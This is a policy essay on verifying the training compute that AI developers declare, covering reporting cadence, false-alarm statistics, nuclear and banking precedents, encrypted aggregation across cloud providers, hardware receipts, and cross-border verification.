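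The same limit applies to a compute threshold that each provider checks alone, which makes compute structuring possible. Egan and Heim recognised this in 2023, when they proposed a threshold based on total operations but added that providers would have to work with one another and with the government to limit evasion.

The rule for cash is still a useful model for a single provider. It requires the bank to combine transactions across branches and accounts, and it fixes the cut-off in advance. But a one-day window would be far too short for compute, because a training run can last several months.

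### What carries over to compute

Shared identifiers are probably the easiest feature to copy. Authorities could require a developer and its provider to use the same reference for each contract and a common format for hours, chip types and dates. They would also need a deadline for resolving mismatches and someone to follow up with companies that missed it. There would be far fewer reports to match than in derivatives. Staff could match the ten statements about Claude in the earlier example by hand, but they would need software to match records of individual jobs.

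The IAEA's distinction between sealed items, which can be counted, and loose material, which has to be measured, also helps with compute declarations. Accelerator-hours resemble sealed items, because the provider and developer can both count them and should reach the same number, while FLOP resembles loose material, because the total depends on an uncertain measurement of utilisation. If a provider reports 40 million H100-hours and the developer reports 39 million, the missing million represents about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. An uncertainty of five percentage points in utilisation changes the total by 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much. An auditor who compared only FLOP could dismiss the missing hours as measurement error, so it makes sense to reconcile hours first and allow no unexplained gap.

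Matching is less helpful for finding out what compute hours were used for. Both parties to a derivative know its terms because they agreed to them, and a laboratory can identify enriched uranium whatever its owner intends to do with it. But a compute provider often cannot tell synthetic data generation from service to customers, so it cannot contradict the developer. It also has little reason to try. The provider and the developer have opposite interests over the number of hours billed, but neither loses money if the developer tells an authority that the hours went to serving customers.

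Compute also leaves no stock that can be measured later. A nuclear plant's material balance ends with a new measurement of the remaining material, which does not depend on the plant's books. An accelerator-hour is gone once it has passed, whether or not anyone used it. Even nuclear accounting fails without that final measurement. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) told Iran that it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted without reports on the affected sites and access to verify them.

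Inspectors can recount the chips, although Avellar and Grunewald describe a case in which a recount may have failed. According to a 2026 US indictment, men linked to the server maker Super Micro set out non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers to hide that the real servers had gone to China. An inspector could have exposed the replicas by checking whether they worked. But testing a genuine chip can't show what it was doing six months earlier, so an auditor has to rely on logs, power readings or saved copies of the model from that time.

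## Should providers report continuously, or should their records be audited periodically?

Nobody can measure an accelerator-hour after it has passed, so an authority has to decide how soon it needs to see the records. It can choose among four designs. With a continuous feed, a compute provider automatically sends usage figures every hour or every day. Under an event-based rule, a company sends a notice when a specified event occurs, such as a developer committing chips to a very large training run. A scheduled report covers a fixed period, such as a month or half a year. In a sample audit, an auditor later picks some customers or dates and examines the original records.

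No known trial has compared these designs on AI compute, so the ratings below rest on reasoning:

| | Continuous feed | Event notice | Scheduled report | Sample audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hours or days | Can arrive before training starts | Up to the whole period, plus preparation time | Months or years |
| Accuracy | Provisional | A forecast | Better, once the provider has closed its books | Best, but only for the sample |
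| Cost to the authority | Staff needed every day | Low | Moderate | High for each customer examined |
| False alarms | Many, unless the limits allow for repeated checks | Few | Few | Few |
| Confidentiality | Reveals when and how hard a customer works | Reveals future plans | Reveals totals | Reveals detailed records of a few customers |
| Scope for prepared records | Hard to rewrite later, but a provider can falsify the feed from the start | A developer can stay silent | A provider has months to adjust its figures | Depends on how much warning the provider gets |

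### How long would an authority wait?

A large cluster can finish a training run long before a periodic report is due. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

If the run began on 1 January, it would reach 10^26 FLOP on 30 January. The authority's wait would then depend on the reporting period:

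| Reporting period | Period closes | Days after the run reached 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 31 January | 1 |
| Quarter | 31 March | 60 |
| Half-year | 30 June | 151 |
| Year | 31 December | 335 |

If providers reported every six months, the reporting period would close five months after the run ended, and the provider would still need time to prepare the report. Most runs take longer than this one. A 100-day run that began on the same date would end on 10 April, 81 days before the period closed.

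How soon monthly reporting reveals the crossing depends partly on the date the run starts. If the run had begun on 3 January, the January report would have shown 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold, and the February report would have been the first to show the crossing. A daily feed avoids this problem and can also give a warning. After one day the cluster would have performed 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and an authority watching the rate would know four weeks ahead that the run could cross the threshold.

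How much the delay matters depends on what the authority can do with the information. Developers usually fine-tune and test a model after pre-training, so an authority that learned of the run in early February might still be able to examine the model before its release. If it learned of the run in July, customers might already have been using the model for months. But if the authority only wanted to check a year's declarations or compile national statistics, a five-month delay would do little harm.

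### When does a developer know how much compute it will use?

A developer plans a large run before any chip starts work on it, so a notice can reach the authority earlier than any usage record. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which the developer learns more about its likely compute:

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of requiring notice then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Approximate model size, most compute available | Very uncertain |
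| Architecture design | 1–3 months before | Design, amount of data, preliminary plan | Still substantially uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Results of small-scale tests | Method may still change |
| Commitment of resources to pre-training | Between a few days and 2 weeks before | Final configuration and chips | Little time for the authority to prepare |
| Start of training | First day | Actual utilisation | Developer has already committed the resources |
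| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Final compute | Too late for prevention |

They recommend notice at the fourth point, when the developer commits its resources. By then it can estimate total compute with high confidence but has not yet used most of it. They also argue that the EU AI Act's two-week deadline should start at this point, because it is the earliest practical one at which the developer can be reasonably certain of crossing the threshold.

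The timings are approximate. The study's summary puts the same commitment three to four weeks before training, which is earlier than in its table. The researchers acknowledge that much of their guidance comes from limited data and informal discussions with AI company employees.

The time between committing chips and starting training affects how useful the notice would be. Suppose a developer committed its chips three days before the 29-day run and then took the full two weeks to notify. The notice would arrive on the eleventh day of training, when the developer had used more than a third of the compute. If it had committed them four weeks ahead, the authority would receive the notice two weeks before training began.

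At this stage the developer could state the number and type of chips for each phase, the expected utilisation and numerical precision, the shortest and longest planned duration, and how it made its estimate. It could not supply test results because the model would not exist yet, so Erben and colleagues suggest two further submissions, one when training ends and another when the model is final.

Their recommendation assumes that training happens in separate runs. If a developer updates a model continuously, compute builds up gradually and the developer never commits to the full amount at a single moment. In that case, they suggest that the developer give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a defined time.

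The length of that time would matter a great deal. Suppose a model has used 4 × 10^24 FLOP so far, and its developer plans to add 10^24 every month. The total will reach the EU threshold of 10^25 after six months. A rule covering the next year would require the developer to notify immediately, while a rule covering the next three months would not require notice for another three months. A developer that decided each month whether to continue could claim that it had never committed to crossing the threshold.

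Providers can also give early warning. According to Egan and Heim, customers often specify how much compute they will use in total when they sign a contract, so a provider could notify the authority before a dishonest customer had used any of it. Because other customers buy more compute as they go along, Egan and Heim want providers to monitor usage continuously and to start detailed identity checks before a customer reaches the threshold.

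### Why do frequent checks raise more false alarms?

Suppose an authority compares the declared usage of 50 customers with a provider's measurements, and each comparison has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest customer. The number of false alarms then depends on how often the authority checks:

- Daily: 50 × 365 × 0.01 ≈ 180 a year
- Quarterly: 50 × 4 × 0.01 = 2 a year

If each alarm took two working days to resolve, handling false alarms about honest customers from the daily checks would occupy more than one and a half full-time staff. Assuming that errors on different days are independent, an honest customer would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm during the year under daily checks, compared with 4% under quarterly checks.

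Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that tests for a change in a fixed set of data are unsuitable for continuous monitoring, because a test repeated whenever new data arrive will eventually signal a change that never happened. They developed tests that limit the overall false-alarm rate however long the monitoring lasts.

The simplest remedy is to raise the limit above which a discrepancy causes an alarm. To bring the daily checks back to two false alarms a year, the authority would have to allow a false alarm in only about one in 9,000 comparisons. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it would have to raise the limit from 2.3 standard deviations to 3.7. A customer could then hide more on any one day without causing an alarm.

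Alternatively, the authority could collect data daily but pool the results before making a decision. Suppose each daily measurement has a random error of 10% of a normal day's usage. Over 90 days the errors partly cancel, and the error in the total is only about 1%. Pooling makes some kinds of concealment much easier to find and others much harder, even if both checks have the same 1% false-alarm rate:

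| What the customer hides | Chance that a check of one day finds it | Chance that a check of the 90-day total finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of its usage every day | 3% | 99% |
| Half a day's usage, on one day only | 99.6% | 4% |

Over 90 days, the daily checks would probably flag the first customer at least once. But they would also flag about 60% of honest customers, so a flag would be weak evidence of dishonesty.

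As in nuclear accounting, pooling daily figures cannot remove an error that is the same every day, so an auditor would still have to test the provider's meter or find another source of data.

### Frequent balances in nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors face the same choice when they look for missing material. They traditionally rely on a full material balance, often once a year. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator instead estimates its stock every few days or weeks, and inspectors test the resulting series of small balances.

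*Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) compared the two approaches at the same false-alarm rate, about one in 20 years. With a yearly balance, inspectors raise an alarm if the unexplained loss exceeds 1.65 standard deviations, which would give them a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 3.3 standard deviations within one year.

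A thief could lower the chance of detection by taking half the material late in one year and half early in the next. Each yearly balance would then have only a 50% chance of detecting its half, and the chance that at least one did would fall to 75%. A developer could exploit half-yearly compute reports in the same way by starting an undeclared run a few weeks before a period ended.

For the frequent balances, the researchers used Page's test, which keeps a running score. After each balance, the inspector adds the latest gap, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for what earlier balances would predict, then subtracts a small allowance. The inspector resets the score to zero if it falls below zero and raises an alarm if it passes a set limit. With an allowance of 0.5, for example, gaps of 0.2, 1.5, 1.0 and 2.0 would produce scores of 0, 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0. Several moderate gaps in a row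 can therefore cause an alarm even if none would do so alone.

| Loss, in standard deviations of the yearly balance | Detected by yearly balances | Detected by Page's test |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3, spread over 12 months in two different years | 75% | 79% |
| 3.3, in a single short period | 95% | 99% |
| 1.65, in a single short period | 50% | 96% |

Frequent testing helped most with the small, sudden loss, and only slightly with the slow one. When Burr and colleagues combined Page's test with a yearly total, they detected the slow loss 88% of the time. The paper gives the result for Page's test alone as 79% in one place and 89% in another, so it is unclear how much the combination added. A moving 12-month total would have detected the same loss 95% of the time, but only if inspectors had known in advance that the loss would last 12 months.

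An older study found a much sharper contrast. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, modelled a large reprocessing plant with 60 balances, each covering five working days. They compared several tests with an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. One test adds up the gaps as they stand, while another applies a version of Page's test to gaps adjusted for earlier results:

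| Loss of plutonium | Detected by adding up the gaps | Detected by Page's test on adjusted gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg, in two short blocks | 9% | 99.9% |
| 500 kg, spread evenly over all 60 balances | 90% | 26% |

Both tests used the same frequent measurements, so their results differed only because they combined those measurements differently. The second test probably missed most of the steady losses because a gap that appears in every balance looks like a faulty instrument, and the adjustment removes it.

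Avenhaus and colleagues also considered a thief who chooses the pattern of losses that is hardest to detect. For a fixed false-alarm rate, the best defence is then a single balance at the end of the period, ignoring the earlier ones, but this is also the slowest. They recommend running two tests side by side, one for steady losses and one for sudden losses, but warn that using every available test at once would produce too many false alarms.

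For compute, a large undeclared training run resembles a sudden loss. The run in the earlier example would use 100,000 chips for a month, and frequent checks would be the best way to find it. If a customer understated its usage by a few per cent all year, that would resemble a steady loss, and an audited annual total would be more likely to reveal it.

These detection rates come from calculation and simulation, and they won't apply directly to data centres, where the errors are different. Avenhaus and colleagues also assumed that the plant operator had not falsified its data, which an authority could not assume about a company with a reason to hide a training run.

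### When people ignore the alarms

According to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), a broken pipe at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, released 83,000 litres of radioactive solution into a sealed cell. The leak may have begun in July 2004. A sensor meant to detect leaks in the cell gave more than 100 spurious alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, and operators investigated only two of them.

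Two samples taken from the cell in November and February contained uranium, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had acted on the results. In March 2005 the plant's material balance showed a large gap, but the safeguards staff believed it was a calculation error. Another calculation in April confirmed that 19 tonnes of material was missing, and a camera inspection then found the leak. The sensor was reading normally at the time because someone had set its air flow wrongly.

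The slower method succeeded where the continuous one had failed, though only on the second attempt and after about nine months. This was an accident at one plant, and nobody was trying to conceal the loss. Still, it suggests that false alarms not only take time to investigate but may also lead staff to stop taking any alarm seriously. If an authority requires providers to monitor usage continuously, it should also require them to record their response to each alarm, so that an auditor can check a sample.

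Scheduled reporting can also fail when regulators don't enforce it. Between 1972 and 1985, US regulators did not enforce banks' duty to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied, according to Egan and Heim. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

### Prepared records

A periodic audit gives a dishonest company time to prepare. According to the indictment in the Super Micro case, one of the men accused of setting out replica servers also posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone present against a list submitted in advance.

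They also propose giving chip owners less time to prepare. The authority would pick chips at random by serial number, and the owner would have only 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. An auditor could treat usage records the same way, by choosing ten past dates at random and asking for the complete logs within two days. A provider might be able to forge one day's logs in that time, but it would be much harder to make ten sets agree with the bills, the power readings and one another.

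With continuous reporting, a provider has to submit each day's figures before it knows which days an auditor will examine, so it cannot change them later without contradicting its earlier submission. But it could submit false figures from the first day, so someone still has to compare a sample of them with evidence the provider does not control.

Heim and colleagues distinguish between keeping records and actively verifying them. In 2024 they found that neither the EU AI Act nor the US executive order then in force had developed a practical way to do robust spot checks. Without such checks, continuous reporting delivers providers' own claims faster but does not verify them.

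### The case for each side, and for combining them

The main argument for continuous monitoring is that it could reveal a large run while there is still time to act. Its simplest form should also be fairly cheap for providers, because they already record chip-hours for billing.

Sending the figures to an authority is more expensive and more sensitive than collecting them. The authority would need secure systems and staff to respond every day, and a daily feed could reveal when a developer has started training its next model. Early figures may also change when the provider corrects its bills. Periodic audits avoid most of these problems and are more accurate because the auditor can examine final records and measured utilisation.

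However, audits cover few customers. If an auditor picks five of a provider's 50 customers at random each year, a dishonest customer has a 10% chance of being picked in any year and a 27% chance of being picked at least once in three years. The auditor could do better by focusing on the largest customers, while still picking some at random so that no customer could be sure of being skipped.

Avellar and Grunewald favour combining methods to check where exported chips are. Their continuous check would measure how quickly a chip responds to a server at a known location. Video inspections would periodically confirm the results, and inspectors would visit in person only for high-risk exports or when something looked wrong. They estimate that the continuous check would cost less than $1 million to develop, and that its servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Those figures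 cover only location checks, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of monitoring usage.

A similar system for compute could combine early notices, provisional monthly totals and audited annual ones. Suppose a developer gave notice in December that it would use 100,000 H100s for 30 days in January, at an expected utilisation of 40%. That would be 72 million accelerator-hours and 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP.

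In early February, the provider would report the hours it had supplied. If it reported 90 million, the authority could ask about the extra 18 million within weeks. If it reported 72 million, the hours would match the plan, but the total compute would still be uncertain. The run would use 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilisation, below a threshold of 10^26, and 1.15 × 10^26 at 45%. The annual audit could determine the total from measured utilisation if the provider had kept the readings.

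The provider could also monitor usage daily and alert the authority only if a customer exceeded its notified plan or approached a threshold without having given notice. The authority would learn of these cases almost as quickly as it would from a continuous feed, without receiving every customer's daily figures. Between audits, this arrangement would depend on the provider's honesty, so the auditor should apply the same alert rule to a sample of old logs and check that every resulting alert appears in the provider's records.

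## Who can hold the combined data without exposing trade secrets?

Whoever combines several providers' figures learns more than any single provider knows. Suppose a developer usually buys 5 million accelerator-hours a month across all its providers, then buys 40 million in March. Anyone with the combined record could infer that the developer had started training a large model, and roughly when a new product might follow. Each provider would also like to know how much the developer buys from the others before negotiating its next contract.

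The record also exposes providers. A provider that reports 12 million H100-hours for a 30-day month has sold the equivalent of about 16,700 chips running continuously. A rival that knew the size of the provider's fleet could work out how much capacity was idle.

The record may also name customers who have nothing to do with large training runs. ITIF, a US think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that creating and sharing customer information would bring new privacy risks for cloud customers. The proposed rules would have covered every foreign customer of US clouds, so a record of only the largest users of AI chips would expose far fewer people.

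The harm from a leak would depend on how detailed the data is. Baker and colleagues consider a list of who owns which clusters much less sensitive than a full declaration of how the clusters were used. In their scheme, a full declaration would include code and the trained model. Monthly totals of hours fall between the two in sensitivity.

### Four possible holders

The ratings in this table rest on reasoning, since none of the four yet holds such a record:

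| Holder | Access | Independence | Staffing | Exposure to theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government registry | Can compel reports, within its legal powers | Independent of the companies, but might use the data for other purposes | Has to recruit specialists | One attractive target |
| Clearing house run by providers | Direct, but only to members' records | Weak, because members compete with some developers and own stakes in others | Members already employ the experts | One target, and members might learn rivals' secrets |
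| Accredited auditors | Depends on the terms of accreditation | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Could grow with demand | Several smaller targets |
| International body | Whatever its member states grant | Potentially the best between rival states | Has to start from nothing | One target with several countries' secrets |

A government registry has the strongest access, though existing law and funding may not be enough. Heim and colleagues suggest a central authority within the US Commerce Department. They point out that the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information for assessments of industry, but does not establish a permanent reporting channel. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the department's Bureau of Industry and Security for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the bureau's resource gap.

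A registry can be closed to the public and still serve several agencies. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can all see exporters' electronic shipment filings, which the government keeps confidential for commercial and security reasons. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could give accredited auditors secure access to the relevant filings. Auditors could receive compute reports in the same way, but the authority should assign the auditors, because an auditor that depends on a provider for its next contract has a reason to avoid awkward findings.

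Heim and colleagues model their international body on the Financial Action Task Force, which promotes consistent rules against money laundering. The task force does not keep a database of bank customers. A similar body for compute would therefore help national registries use the same definitions and exchange information, without needing to hold the combined record itself.

Any central record would need better protection than cloud companies normally provide. Heim and colleagues judge that standard security measures work against most opportunistic attackers but are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. The simplest precaution is to collect less data. Within one country, the authority could hold only the identities and compute totals of large customers, while providers kept the detailed logs and auditors examined samples on site. Someone who stole the central record would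 learn how much compute a developer had bought, but not what each job did.

### How US banks share information

The closest precedent for sharing between compute providers is section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets financial institutions exchange information about suspected money laundering and terrorist financing. Participation is voluntary. The implementing regulation, eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, sets these conditions:

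1. The bank notifies FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, that it intends to share information. It has to renew the notice every year.
2. Before sharing anything, it takes reasonable steps to check that the other institution has also filed a notice.
3. Each bank may use what it receives only to identify or report suspected crimes, to decide whether to accept a customer or transaction, or to comply with the anti-money-laundering rules.
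4. Each bank keeps the information secure and confidential.

In return, the law protects the bank from liability for sharing the information and for not telling the customer that it did so. A bank that breaks the conditions loses this protection. If the exchange leads a bank to suspect a crime, the bank generally has to report it to the government.

In June 2026 FinCEN issued new guidance saying that the protection also covers suspected fraud. According to the U.S. Treasury, the warning signs banks may share include accounts with the same or similar identifying information, which would also help reveal a developer hiding behind several subsidiaries. Banks may share information while the activity is still going on, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026). The OCC, a US bank regulator, notes in its *Notification* (2026) that they may do so even if they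 have no reason to think the recipient deals with the customer.

Legal protection encourages sharing only if companies trust it. Many banks had been wary of sharing information about fraud because they were unsure that the law covered it. According to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, Fincen's guidance that they can share it is only the agency's reading of the statute, no court has tested it, and some experts want Congress to settle the question.

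### What compute providers would need

Compute providers appear to have no equivalent of Section 314(b), which applies to financial institutions that must run anti-money-laundering programmes. None of the compute rules now in force offers similar protection. Heim and colleagues found that providers already exchange some customer information with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk, but warn that sharing details of training runs could raise antitrust problems because the companies compete with each other.

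Egan and Heim cite a statement by the US antitrust agencies on sharing information about cyber threats. It is a helpful precedent, but it concerns cyber threats rather than customers' purchases of compute, and a policy statement gives companies less certainty than a protection written into law.

Copying section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act would not be enough, because it depends on suspicion, and a provider that hosts only part of a divided training run may have no reason to suspect anything. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers protect privacy by reporting only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, which has the same problem. A law for compute would have to allow or require sharing once a customer had used a certain number of accelerator-hours. It could also forbid providers to exchange prices, which an authority does not need to calculate total compute.

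### Matching and adding encrypted records

Providers could find customers they have in common without exchanging their full lists by using private set intersection, a technique Egan and Heim discuss. In one version, each provider scrambles its customers' company registration numbers with its own secret key. The providers then swap the scrambled lists, and each scrambles the other's list again with its own key. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same code.

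The secret keys are essential because company registration numbers are often public. If the providers used a standard code without keys, a rival could encode every number in the register and look for matches. The technique would still miss a developer that used a different subsidiary with each provider, unless the providers had first identified the parent company.

Once the providers have matched a customer, they can add up its hours by joint computation. According to *TL++* (2026), a paper on privacy in machine learning, joint computation lets several parties calculate a result without revealing their inputs. One method, additive secret sharing, suits sums especially well.

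Take the three providers in the earlier example, which reported 40, 25 and 12 million hours. They agree to ignore whole thousands in every sum, so that 1,040 counts as 40. Provider A splits its figure into three parts by choosing two random numbers, 310 and 592, and then the number that makes the sum correct, 138. It keeps the first part and sends one to each of the others. Providers B and C do the same:

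| Millions of hours | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Total, ignoring thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Provider A | 310 | 592 | 138 | 40 |
| From Provider B | 711 | 204 | 110 | 25 |
| From Provider C | 85 | 467 | 460 | 12 |
| Sent to the authority | 106 | 263 | 708 | 77 |

Each provider adds up the parts it holds and sends only that sum to the authority. The authority adds 106, 263 and 708 to get 1,077, then drops the thousands to get 77. It learns the total but no provider's figure, and the providers do not learn the total.

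Even if Providers A and B pooled their information, they could not work out Provider C's figure, because C never revealed its third part. But if the authority published the total, A and B could subtract their combined 65 million hours and get C's 12 million. The authority should keep the total to itself, or announce only whether the customer has crossed a threshold.

Joint computation also hides errors. The total of 77 million still double-counts the 5 million hours that Provider C rented from Provider A, but no one could detect this from the total alone. The providers would have to apply common rules on resold hours and reporting dates before entering their figures, and an auditor would have to check that they had.

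The method also doesn't detect false figures. If Provider C entered 2 million hours instead of 12 million, the calculation would return 67 million with no sign of an error. An auditor could reduce this risk by requiring each provider to submit a sealed digital fingerprint of its figure beforehand. The auditor could later open a sample, check that each figure matches the one entered, and compare it with the bills.

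The mathematics behind this kind of secret sharing is well established. *TL++* cites work by Bonawitz and colleagues that used it to combine machine-learning model updates from many participants. There is no public sign that anyone has tried it on compute declarations.

### Signed receipts from the hardware

A figure that comes straight from the chips would be harder to falsify than one that an employee enters. Baker and colleagues describe "workload certificates", which are statements that a chip would sign after a job to record which code and data produced the result. The chip would run only approved system software and would sign with a secret key that its operator could not read. If anyone altered the statement, the signature would no longer match.

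Receipts could also reduce how much data an authority needs to hold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes combining signed claims from many chips into a single claim, such as that a model's training took less than a certain number of FLOP, without showing the authority the exact number. A tamper-proof enclosure would erase the keys if anyone tried to open it.

The technology is not ready for this use. Baker and colleagues mention an open-source version of the certificates with limited functions, but only outline how a chip could make sure its operator creates every receipt and keeps it. A large training run would also need the chips' confidential-computing features, which protect code and data during processing, to work across thousands of chips. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, these features did not yet support jobs spread over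 several AI chips in April 2025, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

Security is a further obstacle. Baker and colleagues doubt that the protections in current chips, or in the generation after them, can withstand a determined attacker. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in related security technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Still, the researchers accept that existing features might be secure enough.

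Genuine receipts cover only the chips that issue them. If a developer did a fifth of its training on older chips without this feature, the receipts for the rest would all be valid, but their total would be 20% too low. An authority would therefore also need to account for all the chips at a site.

### When the cloud company has a stake in the developer

Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with chips, resell its models and own part of the company. Google also develops Gemini, which competes with Claude. A cloud company that has invested in a developer may gain if the developer stays below a regulatory threshold, so it has a reason to underreport the developer's compute hours. A cloud company that competes with the developer would gain if a clearing house showed members the combined record, because it could see how much the developer buys elsewhere.

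Heim and colleagues suggest rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, so that it is harder for linked companies to collude on false reports. Governments could enforce these rules through operating licences or access to advanced chips. Heim and colleagues also suggest using antitrust law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024. Erben and colleagues warn that a cloud company's data may be weaker evidence when the company is closely integrated with the developer.

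An authority could make the problem visible by stating how much of a developer's total comes from independent suppliers. If a developer used 60 million hours and bought 45 million of them from a cloud company that partly owned the developer, independent suppliers would have confirmed only a quarter of the total. Auditors could then concentrate on the rest.

A clearing house would also need staff who did not work for its members. Joint computation would let it produce totals without seeing each company's figures. Heim and colleagues worry that compliance costs could keep smaller companies out of the market and strengthen the largest cloud providers. They want the technical tools to be available to every provider, possibly as open-source software.

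### Records held in other countries

Even an authority with wide powers at home may be unable to obtain records held abroad. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. To check cloud records, the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or work with other governments, above all the United States.

One proposed alternative is for developers to voluntarily ask their cloud suppliers for records and submit them as proof of compliance. This could work quickly, because the developer consents and the supplier already has the data. The AI Office should receive the records directly from the supplier, so that the developer cannot edit them. A developer could still hide a supplier by not asking it for records, so the arrangement can support a declared figure but cannot show that the declaration is complete.

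Compulsory cross-border reporting is likely to conflict with privacy law. The EU's top court struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. To avoid a similar dispute, Heim and colleagues propose that a provider report each customer to the government of the allied country where that customer is based. Amazon, for example, would report a French developer to the French government, which would pass agreed information to the US government.

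Some countries might refuse to take part in order to attract business, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" that would supply advanced chips only to countries with adequate oversight, but warn that it could harm the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners kept their lead in chips. The US remote-access rule already makes some exports depend on who will use the data centre.

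### States that distrust each other

A club would not solve this problem for rivals such as the United States and China, since neither would give the other its companies' records. Heim and colleagues point out that China requires companies by law to help its intelligence services when asked. They also note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts.

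Nuclear arms control offers two precedents. The IAEA verifies agreements among many countries, while the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly. Baker and colleagues propose a technical arrangement that could suit either approach. The inspected state would bring its confidential declarations to a small "trusted cluster" of computers, and only a brief result, such as whether the state had complied, would leave the building.

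The two sides would divide control of the cluster. The verifier would supply, secure and operate the computers so it could trust the results. The inspected state would control the surrounding room, supervise the operators, search them for storage devices as they left, and block radio signals and other hidden ways of sending data out. It would also limit how much information each test could release, because a verifier could otherwise design tests to extract trade secrets.

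Any sensors that the verifier installed in the data centres would need similar precautions. Both sides would agree on a simple, published design, scan the devices and take a random sample apart to look for hidden functions. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that trusted clusters still had to be built, as did much of the hardware and software for checking what the chips had done.
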